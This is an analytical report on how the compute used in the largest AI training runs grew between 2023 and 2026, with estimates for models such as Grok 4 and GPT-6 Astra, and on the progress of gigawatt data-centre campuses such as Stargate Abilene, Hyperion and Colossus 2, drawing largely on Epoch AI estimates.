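Why OpenAI would want to use two-thirds of its capacity on one run is less clear. At the end of 2025, it could already have trained a model on several times the share of its chips that Astra received, but it also needed chips for experiments and for its users. The need for larger RL runs may change how it divides its chips among these uses.

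A low but constant share makes training runs smaller without slowing their growth. If OpenAI always gave its largest run 5% of its compute, that run would grow as fast as the company's total compute but remain one-sixteenth the size that the projection's 80% would allow. Runs would grow more slowly than total compute only if the share kept falling, for example because inference and experiments kept growing faster than everything else.

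## The largest training runs of 2024–2026 against the growth path

The largest known runs of 2025 were either roughly on the growth path of 4x to 5x a year or well ahead of it, depending on which model the path starts from. Leading developers have said so little about their 2026 runs that outsiders have to estimate them from chip counts, prices and remarks in interviews.

### Where the path starts

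The rate of 4x to 5x a year comes from Epoch AI's analysis of models released up to May 2024, and it summarises several slightly different trends. For all notable models since 2010, training compute grew 4.1x a year, the same rate as in the 2024 projection. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, it grew 5.3x a year over the whole period but only 4.2x after 2018. For the ten largest language models, it grew about 5x a year after mid-2020, with a 90% interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Epoch AI left out two Go-playing programs from DeepMind that had used huge amounts of compute on simulated games. Including them would lower the 4.2x rate to 3.3x.

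Epoch AI also checked whether the 4–5x range would have predicted the largest models of 2023. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 1e25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4e25 for December 2023, when Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Growth of 5x gives 3e25 and 8e25. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2e25 and 5e25, both within the predicted ranges. This is a weak test, because the same two models are in the data behind the 4–5x range. A forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have found rates between 3.2x and 6.9x.

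GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP. If the path starts there, the largest run t years after March 2023 is

2.1e25 × 4ᵗ at the lower rate, or 2.1e25 × 5ᵗ at the higher rate

The 2024 projection started instead from Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8e25 FLOP in July 2024, and this gives much lower values.

| Date | From GPT-4, 4x a year | From GPT-4, 5x a year | From Llama 3.1 405B, 4x a year | From Llama 3.1 405B, 5x a year |
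|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 8e25 | 1.1e26 | – | – |
| March 2025 | 3e26 | 5e26 | 9e25 | 1.1e26 |
| March 2026 | 1.3e27 | 2.6e27 | 4e26 | 5e26 |
| End of 2026 | 4e27 | 9.5e27 | 1.1e27 | 1.9e27 |

At 4x a year, the path from GPT-4 is about 3.6 times as high as the path from Llama, a lead of eleven months. The GPT-4 path reaches 1e27 FLOP in late December 2025, and the Llama path in December 2026. The gap exists because Llama 3.1 405B was not an especially large run for its date. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had probably used more compute seven months earlier. Llama's advantage as a starting point is that Meta published the figures needed to calculate its training compute, while the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra are outside estimates.

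### How outsiders estimate a run's size

Few developers of leading models still publish parameter and token counts, so most estimates use the hardware formula, which requires a guess at utilisation. There is little data to guide that guess. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it examined the causes of growth in training compute. Run length is another common source of error. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training, so anyone who assumes that a new run lasted as long as an older one will tend to underestimate its compute.

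The estimate for GPT-4 is of this kind. Transformer cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, that put the run at about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, those chips could do at most

25,000 × 312e12 × 8.2e6 ≈ 6.4e25 FLOP

so 2.1e25 implies a utilisation of about 33%. That is plausible, but so is 25% or 40%. An error in GPT-4's size would shift every later value on its path by the same factor.

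Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve between compute and score, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median. To measure the error, it hid the compute of one known model at a time and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of 5. The method gave 2.6e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, against an actual 3.8e25, and 4.6e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, against an actual 1.0e24.

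Compute estimates based on test scores are also biased. They come out too high for newer models, which need less compute for the same score as methods improve, and too low for very large models that perform poorly for their size. Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate compute for reasoning models, whose results depend partly on how much they write before answering.

Epoch AI labels each figure in its main database as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, in either direction. At 4x a year, a factor of 10 is 20 months of growth, so an estimate that uncertain is of little use for judging whether growth was 4x or 2x in a given year.

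### The largest known runs

The table combines two sets of Epoch AI estimates. One is a list, dating from about mid-2025, of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, which includes a precision rating for each figure. The other is a dataset on compute trends that covers models up to September 2025. The table gives both figures where they differ substantially.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Method | Precision |
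|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Chips and length of run | Low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Test scores and hardware | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Parameters and tokens | High |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 or 4.6e26 | Chips, length of run and xAI's statements | High |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 or 2.1e26 | Test scores, for the lower figure | Low |
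| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | Scaled up from Grok 3 | Unrated |

The list with the 4.6e26 figure for Grok 3 stops before Grok 4, so the lower figure is probably a later revision. The two Grok 3 figures are close, but the two for GPT-4.5 differ by more than a factor of three, and the higher one is more credible. GPT-4.5 was disappointing for its size, and a method based on test scores underestimates the training compute of such a model. The higher figure also fits Epoch AI's view that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4.

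### Working out Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI had 100,000 H100s running in its Colossus data centre from 2 September 2024, and it released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, 168 days later. In 16-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation, those chips would do

100,000 × 989e12 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4e24 FLOP a day

At that speed, a run of 3.5e26 FLOP takes about 102 days and a run of 4.6e26 takes about 135. Either would fit between the two dates and leave at least a month for final training and testing. Even if all 100,000 chips had been training Grok 3 until the day of its release, the total would have been only 5.7e26. xAI could have exceeded this by using 8-bit arithmetic or adding some of the chips that arrived during the winter. Still, the dates leave much less room for error in this estimate than in estimates for most closed models.

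The estimate for Grok 4 is less certain. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, relying on company statements that it describes as often vague. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours. Colossus had 200,000 chips by the time Grok 3 came out, so this is equivalent to about 51 days of the whole cluster, and xAI had almost five months between the two releases. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, that many hours would give

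246e6 × 3,600 × 989e12 ≈ 8.8e26 FLOP

A total of 5e26 FLOP therefore implies a utilisation of 57%. This is near the top of the usual range of 20% to 60% and surprisingly high for a model trained with so much reinforcement learning. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, 29% would be enough, which is more believable. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the same hours give only 3.5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's lower figure for Grok 3.

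Epoch AI calculated the cost of Grok 4 in two ways, once from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour and once from the falling value of the chips plus the price of 310 GWh of electricity. Both calculations gave $490 million, but both use the same figure of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is no evidence that this figure is right.

Grok 4's training compute can also be estimated from the chart that Toby Ord read as showing equal compute for pre-training and RL. This estimate assumes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 with 3.5e26 FLOP, the same as Grok 3. If "equal compute" means equal FLOP, the total is 7e26. If it means equal chip-hours, and utilisation during RL was 15% instead of 40%, RL adds only 1.3e26 and the total is 4.8e26. With the higher figure for Grok 3, these totals would be 9.2e26 and 6.3e26. All four are below the 1e27 that some observers attribute to xAI, a claim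 Transformer calls dubious. About 5e26 is a reasonable estimate for Grok 4, but the true figure could be nearly twice as high or a third lower.

### Growth in 2024 and 2025

If training compute had grown 4x to 5x a year from GPT-4, the largest run would have used between 3.1e26 and 4.7e26 FLOP by the time xAI released Grok 3. Both estimates of Grok 3's training compute fall in that range, and they imply that the largest run had grown 4.3x to 5.0x a year since GPT-4. This is the best evidence that the trend continued after the 2024 projection, because outsiders can estimate Grok 3's training compute fairly well.

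Grok 4 came out less than five months later, in July 2025. By then the path from GPT-4 had risen to 5.2e26 at the lower rate, so a run of 5e26 was just below it. On the path from Llama 3.1 405B, the 2024 projection's own starting point, the same run was about three times as large as expected and almost eleven months early.

Growth in 2024 and 2025 is hard to judge separately because only a few models set records. No model released in 2024 has an estimate above that of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so by release date the largest known run did not grow that year, and in 2025 it grew tenfold. But xAI must have done most of Grok 3's training in the last four months of 2024. If each run is counted in the year its training took place, the largest run grew 7x to 9x in 2024, from about 5e25 FLOP to between 3.5e26 and 4.6e26, and only 1.1x to 1.4x in 2025. The 2024 growth put it back on the path from GPT-4 after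 a slow start to the year.

The record for 2025 therefore supports 4x annual growth only if it includes work that xAI did in 2024. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 would have reached between 1.0e27 and 1.9e27 FLOP by the end of 2025, and the largest known run was half the lower value. Developers may have held back from larger runs, or someone may have done one without publishing its size.

### Smaller models often performed better

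Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used no more than three times its training compute, which amounts to growth of less than 1.6x a year. For example, it estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, used 1.6e25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released almost a year later, used 3.3e25.

A statement from Anthropic, reproduced in Willison (2025), gives some support to the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company said that the model would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. The cost alone is compatible with anything from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, so Anthropic could not have secretly matched Grok 3's training compute with this model.

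Grok 4, by contrast, had the most training compute of any known model but was not clearly better than models trained with less, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". A study in mid-2025 would have found compute growing about 4x a year if it tracked the largest runs, but almost no growth since GPT-4 if it tracked the best models.

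GPT-6 Astra belongs to both trends. It came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, and OpenAI claims it is state of the art in software engineering, science and several other fields. Based on its chip count, the run used an estimated 3e26 to 1e27 FLOP, 9 to 30 times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet eighteen months earlier. That would mean training compute for the best models grew roughly 4x to 9x a year, fast enough to close much of the gap that had opened between them and the largest runs.

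### What developers no longer disclose

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP has 33 entries. Eight of them, all from OpenAI or Google and mostly from 2025, have no compute estimate. Epoch AI inferred from their performance and their developers' resources that they probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP. Its September 2025 dataset has no compute figure for any of Google's leading language models after Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, although Google DeepMind had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

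The largest known run is only a lower limit on the largest run anyone has done. xAI probably has the largest known run partly because Elon Musk likes to announce how many chips the company has. In September 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known run, but that entry may have been out of date, because the same summary named New Carlisle as the largest known data centre months after Colossus 2 had overtaken it.

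Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still says that compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. This rate is also a poor guide to the most recent runs. It is fitted to six years of data, so one slow year would hardly change it, and it cannot reflect models for which there are no figures.

Missing compute figures also make forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the largest run would grow 4.6x a year and predicted about 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later. The dataset that ends in September 2025 has three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 may be a fourth. Part of this large apparent shortfall may be models that exist but have no published compute figure. Even for 2023, when developers were more open, Epoch AI had compute figures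 for only 44 of 70 notable models.

Several companies had enough chips for a larger secret run. A run of 1e27 FLOP in 100 days, in 16-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation, takes

1e27 ÷ (989e12 × 0.40 × 8.64e6) ≈ 290,000 H100-equivalents

This would have been 17% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, 18% of Google DeepMind's, 25% of Anthropic's, 29% of Meta's and 48% of xAI's, according to Epoch AI's estimates. A single site could also have done it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs each month, or about 4e26 FLOP in total. Over three months that comes to 1.3e27 FLOP, the value for March 2026 on the 4x path from GPT-4.

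The capacity for a giant run does not show that anyone secretly did one, and there is evidence that OpenAI did not. According to Greg Brockman, Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. In 100 days, an earlier run on 100,000 H100s would have used about 3.4e26 FLOP, and one on 100,000 of the newer GB200s about 8.6e26. So OpenAI is unlikely to have done a run much above 1e27 in 2025. There is no similar statement about Google, so a secret run there could have kept the largest run on the growth path through 2025, but nothing public indicates that there was one.

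### What can be inferred about 2026

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented run of 2026, and even its length is unknown. According to *GPT 6*, a page that collects statements about the model, Sam Altman said on 12 March 2026 that OpenAI was training what he expected to be the best model in the world at its first site in Abilene. He did not name it, but it was very probably Astra. OpenAI began to release Astra in early September, about 175 days later. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 GB200s do 1e20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 175 days of training would give

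1e20 × 175 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5e27 FLOP

This estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI needed part of that time for testing and because RL lowers utilisation. But the true figure could also be higher, since training may have begun well before Altman's remark, and 8-bit arithmetic could double the total to 3e27.

The growth path from GPT-4, at 4x a year, had reached 2.6e27 FLOP by the time Astra was released. Training Astra with that much compute in 16-bit arithmetic would have taken about 300 days, far longer than any run whose length is public. The path had risen more than 120-fold since GPT-4, while Astra's chips together had about 32 times the peak speed of the 25,000 A100s that trained GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to close the remaining gap of almost 4x through longer training, higher utilisation or 8-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, about five months would have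 been enough, so Astra could have been on the path. But DeepSeek's 8-bit training did no more computation per chip-hour than Meta's 16-bit training, and Astra's RL probably lowered its utilisation further.

Growth of 4x a year from Llama 3.1 405B would reach only about 7e26 FLOP by September 2026, which is in the middle of the likely range for Astra. Astra, a single run that OpenAI has confirmed, may therefore be enough to keep growth on the 2024 projection's schedule. But it is small compared with OpenAI's past increases in compute. If compute had kept growing a hundredfold per GPT generation, a GPT-6 would have taken 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, or 2e29 FLOP, the same size as the run the 2024 projection gave for 2030. Astra probably took 14 to 48 times as much as GPT-4, which is growth of 2x to 3x a year.

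There is less evidence about Anthropic's training compute. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, compared with $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. A higher price may mean a larger model, but it is poor evidence of training compute. If Mythos had five times as many active parameters as Opus 4.6, pre-training would have taken five times the compute with the same number of tokens, or 25 times with five times as many tokens. Or the price may mostly reflect a shortage of chips and customers' willingness to pay for the best model. With a quarter of the compute it had at the end of 2025, Anthropic could have trained a model of 1e27 FLOP in 100 days, but no public information shows whether it did.

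Growth since Grok 4 could therefore have been anywhere from zero to the old trend. If Astra took 5e26 FLOP or less, and no other developer did a bigger run, the largest run has not grown since July 2025. If Astra took 1e27, growth has been about 1.8x a year. Growth continued at nearly 5x a year only if Astra took 3e27, which requires favourable assumptions about both the run's length and its arithmetic. The middle of the range suggests slower growth than in 2023 and 2024, but the data are too poor to rule out either extreme.

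RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. On the growth path from GPT-4, that should have happened by the end of 2025. Astra may already have reached this threshold, but that is difficult to determine without a figure from OpenAI, so the uncertainty may last.

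OpenAI's next large run should be easier to tell apart from Grok 4, however long it lasts. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor. If all were GB200s and spent 100 days on one run, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3.5e27 FLOP. At 4x growth a year, the path from GPT-4 reaches that size in late November 2026, so a run of that size in 2027 would still be late. On the path from Llama 3.1 405B, it would be on time as late as October 2027.

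## Stargate and other gigawatt campuses, announced and built

OpenAI reportedly plans to use 400,000 chips for Astra's successor. Its campus in Abilene, Texas, has room for about that many, in eight buildings with roughly 50,000 chips each. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the largest of several data-centre projects that American companies announced in 2025. By the end of November 2026, Abilene was complete or nearly so, but most of the other campuses had only part of their promised capacity, and some had no chips.

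### Stargate

President Donald Trump announced Stargate in January 2025. The partners, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, planned to spend up to $500 billion and build up to 10 GW of capacity, according to w.media's *Did Oracle and OpenAI scrap Texas data center expansion plans?* (2026). That budget looks sufficient, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a typical AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including chips. The partners have not consistently used either IT power or facility power as their measure, but 10 GW would cost about $380 billion if they meant the former and about $300 billion if they meant the latter.

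In September 2025 the partners named five more sites, bringing the plan to 7 GW of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). By April 2026 there were seven US sites, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at all of them.

| Site | Planned facility power | State in spring 2026 | Expected completion |
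|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Two of eight buildings running | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | First building partly roofed | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | First building partly roofed | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 |
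| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land | Unknown |

The seven sites add up to more than 9 GW. Epoch AI calculates that this could power about 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But about half of the planned power was at the three sites where construction had got no further than foundations.

In April, Epoch AI thought four of Abilene's buildings were running. Oracle then gave the running capacity as 200 MW, which is two buildings, and Epoch AI now dates the third and fourth to May. In September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW of IT power. Nobody has confirmed that the last two are open, but Epoch AI estimates from the pace of earlier buildings that they opened around 1 November, bringing the site to 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Including cooling, that is about 1.2 GW, roughly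 an eighth of the capacity Trump had announced 22 months earlier.

Stargate also has a site in the United Arab Emirates, which the local company G42 owns. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to have its first 250,000 H100-equivalents that December and about 2 million at the start of 2028.

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but gave up the additional 900 MW in March 2026. Microsoft took over that part of the project, which the developer Crusoe is building next door (O'Brien, 2026). Bloomberg attributed the decision to stalled financing talks and a change in OpenAI's needs, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* quotes OpenAI executive Sachin Katti as saying instead that the company chose to put the capacity in other locations. Oracle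 called the reports false, but Tom's Hardware noted that Oracle's statement did not address whether it had dropped the lease.

The buildings are still going ahead. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 672 MW of IT power there in late 2027, with a newer generation of Nvidia chips. So the change of tenant reduced the capacity OpenAI can use at one site but not the total the industry expects to build.

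### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google

The other large campuses have had similar problems, though Meta's Hyperion may be ahead of schedule. The third and fourth columns give Epoch AI's latest estimates of IT power. Facility power is 20% to 40% higher.

| Campus | Promise or forecast in 2025 | Running in 2026 | Now expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 3.3 GW by late 2027 | 369 MW | 2,263 MW in May 2028 |
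| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 1 GW in 2026 | 676 MW | 1,022 MW in July 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 2 GW by 2030, later 5 GW | 0 MW | 1,632 MW in January 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 2.2 GW, no date | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in March 2028 |

Microsoft planned to open Fairwater in early 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *Microsoft Fairwater Center*, and the first building started in April. Plans for the later buildings have changed much more. In *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI forecast 3.3 GW for the campus. Microsoft has since redesigned the second half of the campus, which will now have nine buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* implies that the new design will bring facility power to about 2.7 GW, half a year or more later than the old forecast. Epoch AI had described its 3.3 GW figure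 as more speculative than its other estimates, so Microsoft may have cut its plans by less than these numbers suggest.

Meta said in July 2025 that Prometheus would be a 1 GW cluster starting in 2026, according to Economy Middle East. To build it quickly, Meta put many of the chips in weatherproof tents, but the tents were ready before the power supply. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from August 2026 in which four of the six tents beside one new gas plant were warm. Twelve more tents further north looked finished, but the plant meant to supply the first six of them was not yet running. Cleanview lists two 200 MW gas plants due in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that both were fully running by 30 November, which would have raised the site from 471 MW to 676 MW. Six of the tents must wait for a third gas plant, due in 2028.

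Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana still has no chips, but it may reach its first target, 2 GW by 2030, about two years early. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 MW of IT power, or about 2 GW for the whole site, in January 2028. Two of its buildings had roofs by April 2026, and new power stations for a 1.8 GW connection were due by December. Meta promises 5 GW later, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that this much is coming to the site.

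New Carlisle has about 1.2 GW running across the whole site, more than any of the other three. Amazon plans 30 buildings and 2.2 GW there, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), which described the campus as fully operational when seven buildings were running. Epoch AI now counts 18 running buildings, though it estimates the start dates of the last two by assuming that a building starts about five months after its roof is complete, or later if its cooling is unfinished. Another 14 are due in 2028.

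Google has no single campus as large as these. In Epoch AI's June data, it had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, spread across 14 sites. The largest site, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000. In *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, the commentator measuredai expected Google's four campuses around New Albany to reach a combined total of about 1 GW by 2026. Google's largest project in the June data is Goodnight, in Texas, with 2 million H100-equivalents due in October 2027.

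### How Epoch AI measures a site

Few owners publish the capacity of their sites, so nearly all of these figures are estimates. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and most data centres remove it with equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images and calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

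The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. In one test, the method gave 210.5 MW of cooling for a Google building with seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But the method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Fairwater building for cooling towers, it got an impossible 1.5 GW. Amazon's buildings have no visible cooling equipment, so Epoch AI relies on permits, roof dates and press reports for them.

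Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity from its power and the type of chip it uses. If the owner hasn't disclosed the chip, Epoch AI goes by what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. For a site that opens in 2028, it has to assume which chips will be available. Epoch AI assumes 2.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power for Hyperion, compared with 1.2 million at Abilene, so about half of Hyperion's projected computing capacity depends on better chips.

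Epoch AI estimates that it covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a range of 30% to 78%, up from 26% at the end of March. It looks for the largest sites first, so most of the missing capacity is probably at smaller sites, although it could have missed a large site outside the United States. Epoch AI says that the average power consumption of these data centres is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

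### The record for a single site

In June 2026 Epoch AI used these estimates to work out which data centre had been the largest at each date since August 2024.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
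| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

A line through these points rises 3.3x a year, doubling the record every seven months. With so few points, an error in one site can change the slope noticeably. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity and within three months of the true date. To test the effect of such errors, it randomly shifted every site's size and date, found the new record holders and refitted the line, repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 90% of results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x a year, a range Epoch AI calls illustrative. Over three and a half years, the lower rate would multiply the record by 18 and the higher one by 300.

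Two of the points have turned out to be wrong. Epoch AI now thinks Prometheus had 419,000 H100-equivalents from January to August 2026, so it never held the record. Removing it makes little difference to the line, because New Carlisle had nearly as much computing capacity on both dates.

More recent data fit the trend well. Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100-equivalents at the end of November, close to the trend line's value of about 1.45 million for that date. In November 2025, Epoch AI had forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million.

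As of June, Epoch AI expected the record to stall, with no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then to return to trend around the start of 2028. That return depended on Hyperion and on QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa. At the end of October, Epoch AI lowered its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Its projection for Hyperion has risen from 3.7 million to 4.1 million.

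The line reaches about 5.3 million in January 2028, so Hyperion alone would come close to it, given the size of the errors. The gap is larger by May 2028, when the line is at about 8 million and the largest site that Epoch AI expects, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 4.5 million. To stay on the line after that, a company would have to expand an existing site soon or build a new one unusually fast.

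Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. Computing capacity grew 3.3x a year, which suggests that capacity per watt improved about 1.4x a year. xAI's two sites give a more direct comparison. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt in February 2025, and Colossus 2 had about 1,180 in November 2026, an improvement of 1.3x a year. The 2024 projection had assumed 1.28x.

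The site with the most power does not always have the most computing capacity. In early November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first for power, with 1,037 MW against 824 MW at Abilene. Abilene still had about a quarter more computing capacity, because the Amazon Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle do less work per watt than the latest Nvidia chips at Abilene.

### What size of run a campus could do

Suppose that a whole site works on one run for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic. A utilisation of 30% allows for some reinforcement learning. Each H100-equivalent then contributes

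1.979e15 × 0.30 × 8.64e6 ≈ 5.1e21 FLOP

A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents could do a run of about 6e27 FLOP, and one with 3.7 million could do about 2e28.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.48 million | 8e27 FLOP |
| Abilene, November 2026 | 1.02 million | 5e27 FLOP |
| New Carlisle, November 2026 | 0.82 million | 4e27 FLOP |
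| Prometheus, November 2026 | 0.77 million | 4e27 FLOP |
| Fairwater Atlanta, November 2026 | 0.77 million | 4e27 FLOP |
| Hyperion, January 2028 | 4.1 million | 2e28 FLOP |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, May 2028 | 4.5 million | 2e28 FLOP |

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need 39 million H100-equivalents, 26 times the capacity of Colossus 2. If the capacity of the largest site kept growing 3.3x a year, it would reach that level in the second half of 2029. At 2.3x a year, it would get there in late 2030, and at 5.1x, in late 2028.

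The electricity for such a site would be hard to find. With the chips that Epoch AI assumes for Hyperion, 39 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 GW of IT power. A 300-day run would need a third of that, about 5 GW, roughly what Epoch AI calculated in 2024. Chips released after 2028 would lower both figures.

The capacity of the largest site is also growing more slowly than the 4.1x a year that the 2024 projection assumed for training runs. Runs can still grow at that rate for a while if developers use only part of their largest sites now, but a run confined to one campus would eventually fall behind it. Epoch AI calculated in November 2025 that the largest run of late 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents if past trends continued. On current projections, no single site will have that many until January 2028.

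### Why a campus may not be one cluster

Epoch AI defines a data centre as a group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with a common owner or operator. The buildings may have no fast network between them. Prometheus, for instance, consists of tents, rented space and ordinary data-centre buildings along the length of a business park. Companies can also share a campus. Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of Fairwater Wisconsin, although PPC Land reports that Microsoft describes it as one "seamless cluster".

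Abilene provides some evidence that a single training run can span neighbouring buildings. When Sam Altman said in March 2026 that OpenAI was training a new model there, the site had two buildings running, with about 100,000 chips in total. OpenAI later said that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If Astra was that model, its run probably used the whole operating site, at least at first. If Astra's successor is trained across all eight buildings, the calculation above gives a run of about 5e27 FLOP.

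A cluster can also span more than one campus. New Carlisle is part of Amazon's Project Rainier, which has a million Trainium2 chips across three states, according to Albergotti (2025) in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*. He reported that Anthropic's Claude was running on those chips, but this does not mean that a single training run had used all of them. Epoch AI says that multi-campus clusters are uncommon and that developers have demonstrated them only below the largest scale.

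If training across sites worked at full scale, the record for a single campus would matter much less. Google's 14 sites together could have done a run of about 9e27 FLOP in mid-2026, more than Colossus 2 could do in November. Google would have had to stop all other work at those sites and connect sites hundreds of kilometres apart.

### How much weight to give an announcement

Announced capacity is easier to judge when sorted by what already exists at each site. The table shows one way a forecaster might count it.

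| Stage | Typical evidence | How to count the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Total without sites | A press statement | Not at all for the next two years |
| Land | A purchase, cleared ground | As possible, with no fixed date |
| Permit | Air-quality or building permits | As possible, with an uncertain tenant |
| Power contract | Utility filings, orders for gas turbines | As an upper limit on the site's size |
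| Construction | Foundations, then roofs and cooling units | Probable, but late |
| Chips running | Owner's statements, infrared images | In full, building by building |

Counting only sites under construction works for forecasts a year or two ahead but is far too pessimistic for longer ones. In January 2025, Abilene was the only Stargate site where construction had begun, so a forecaster using this method would have expected about 1.2 GW of the promised 10 GW. Stargate had about 1.2 GW in the US at the end of November 2026. But the forecast would have missed the other US sites, which are due to add about 8 GW by 2029.

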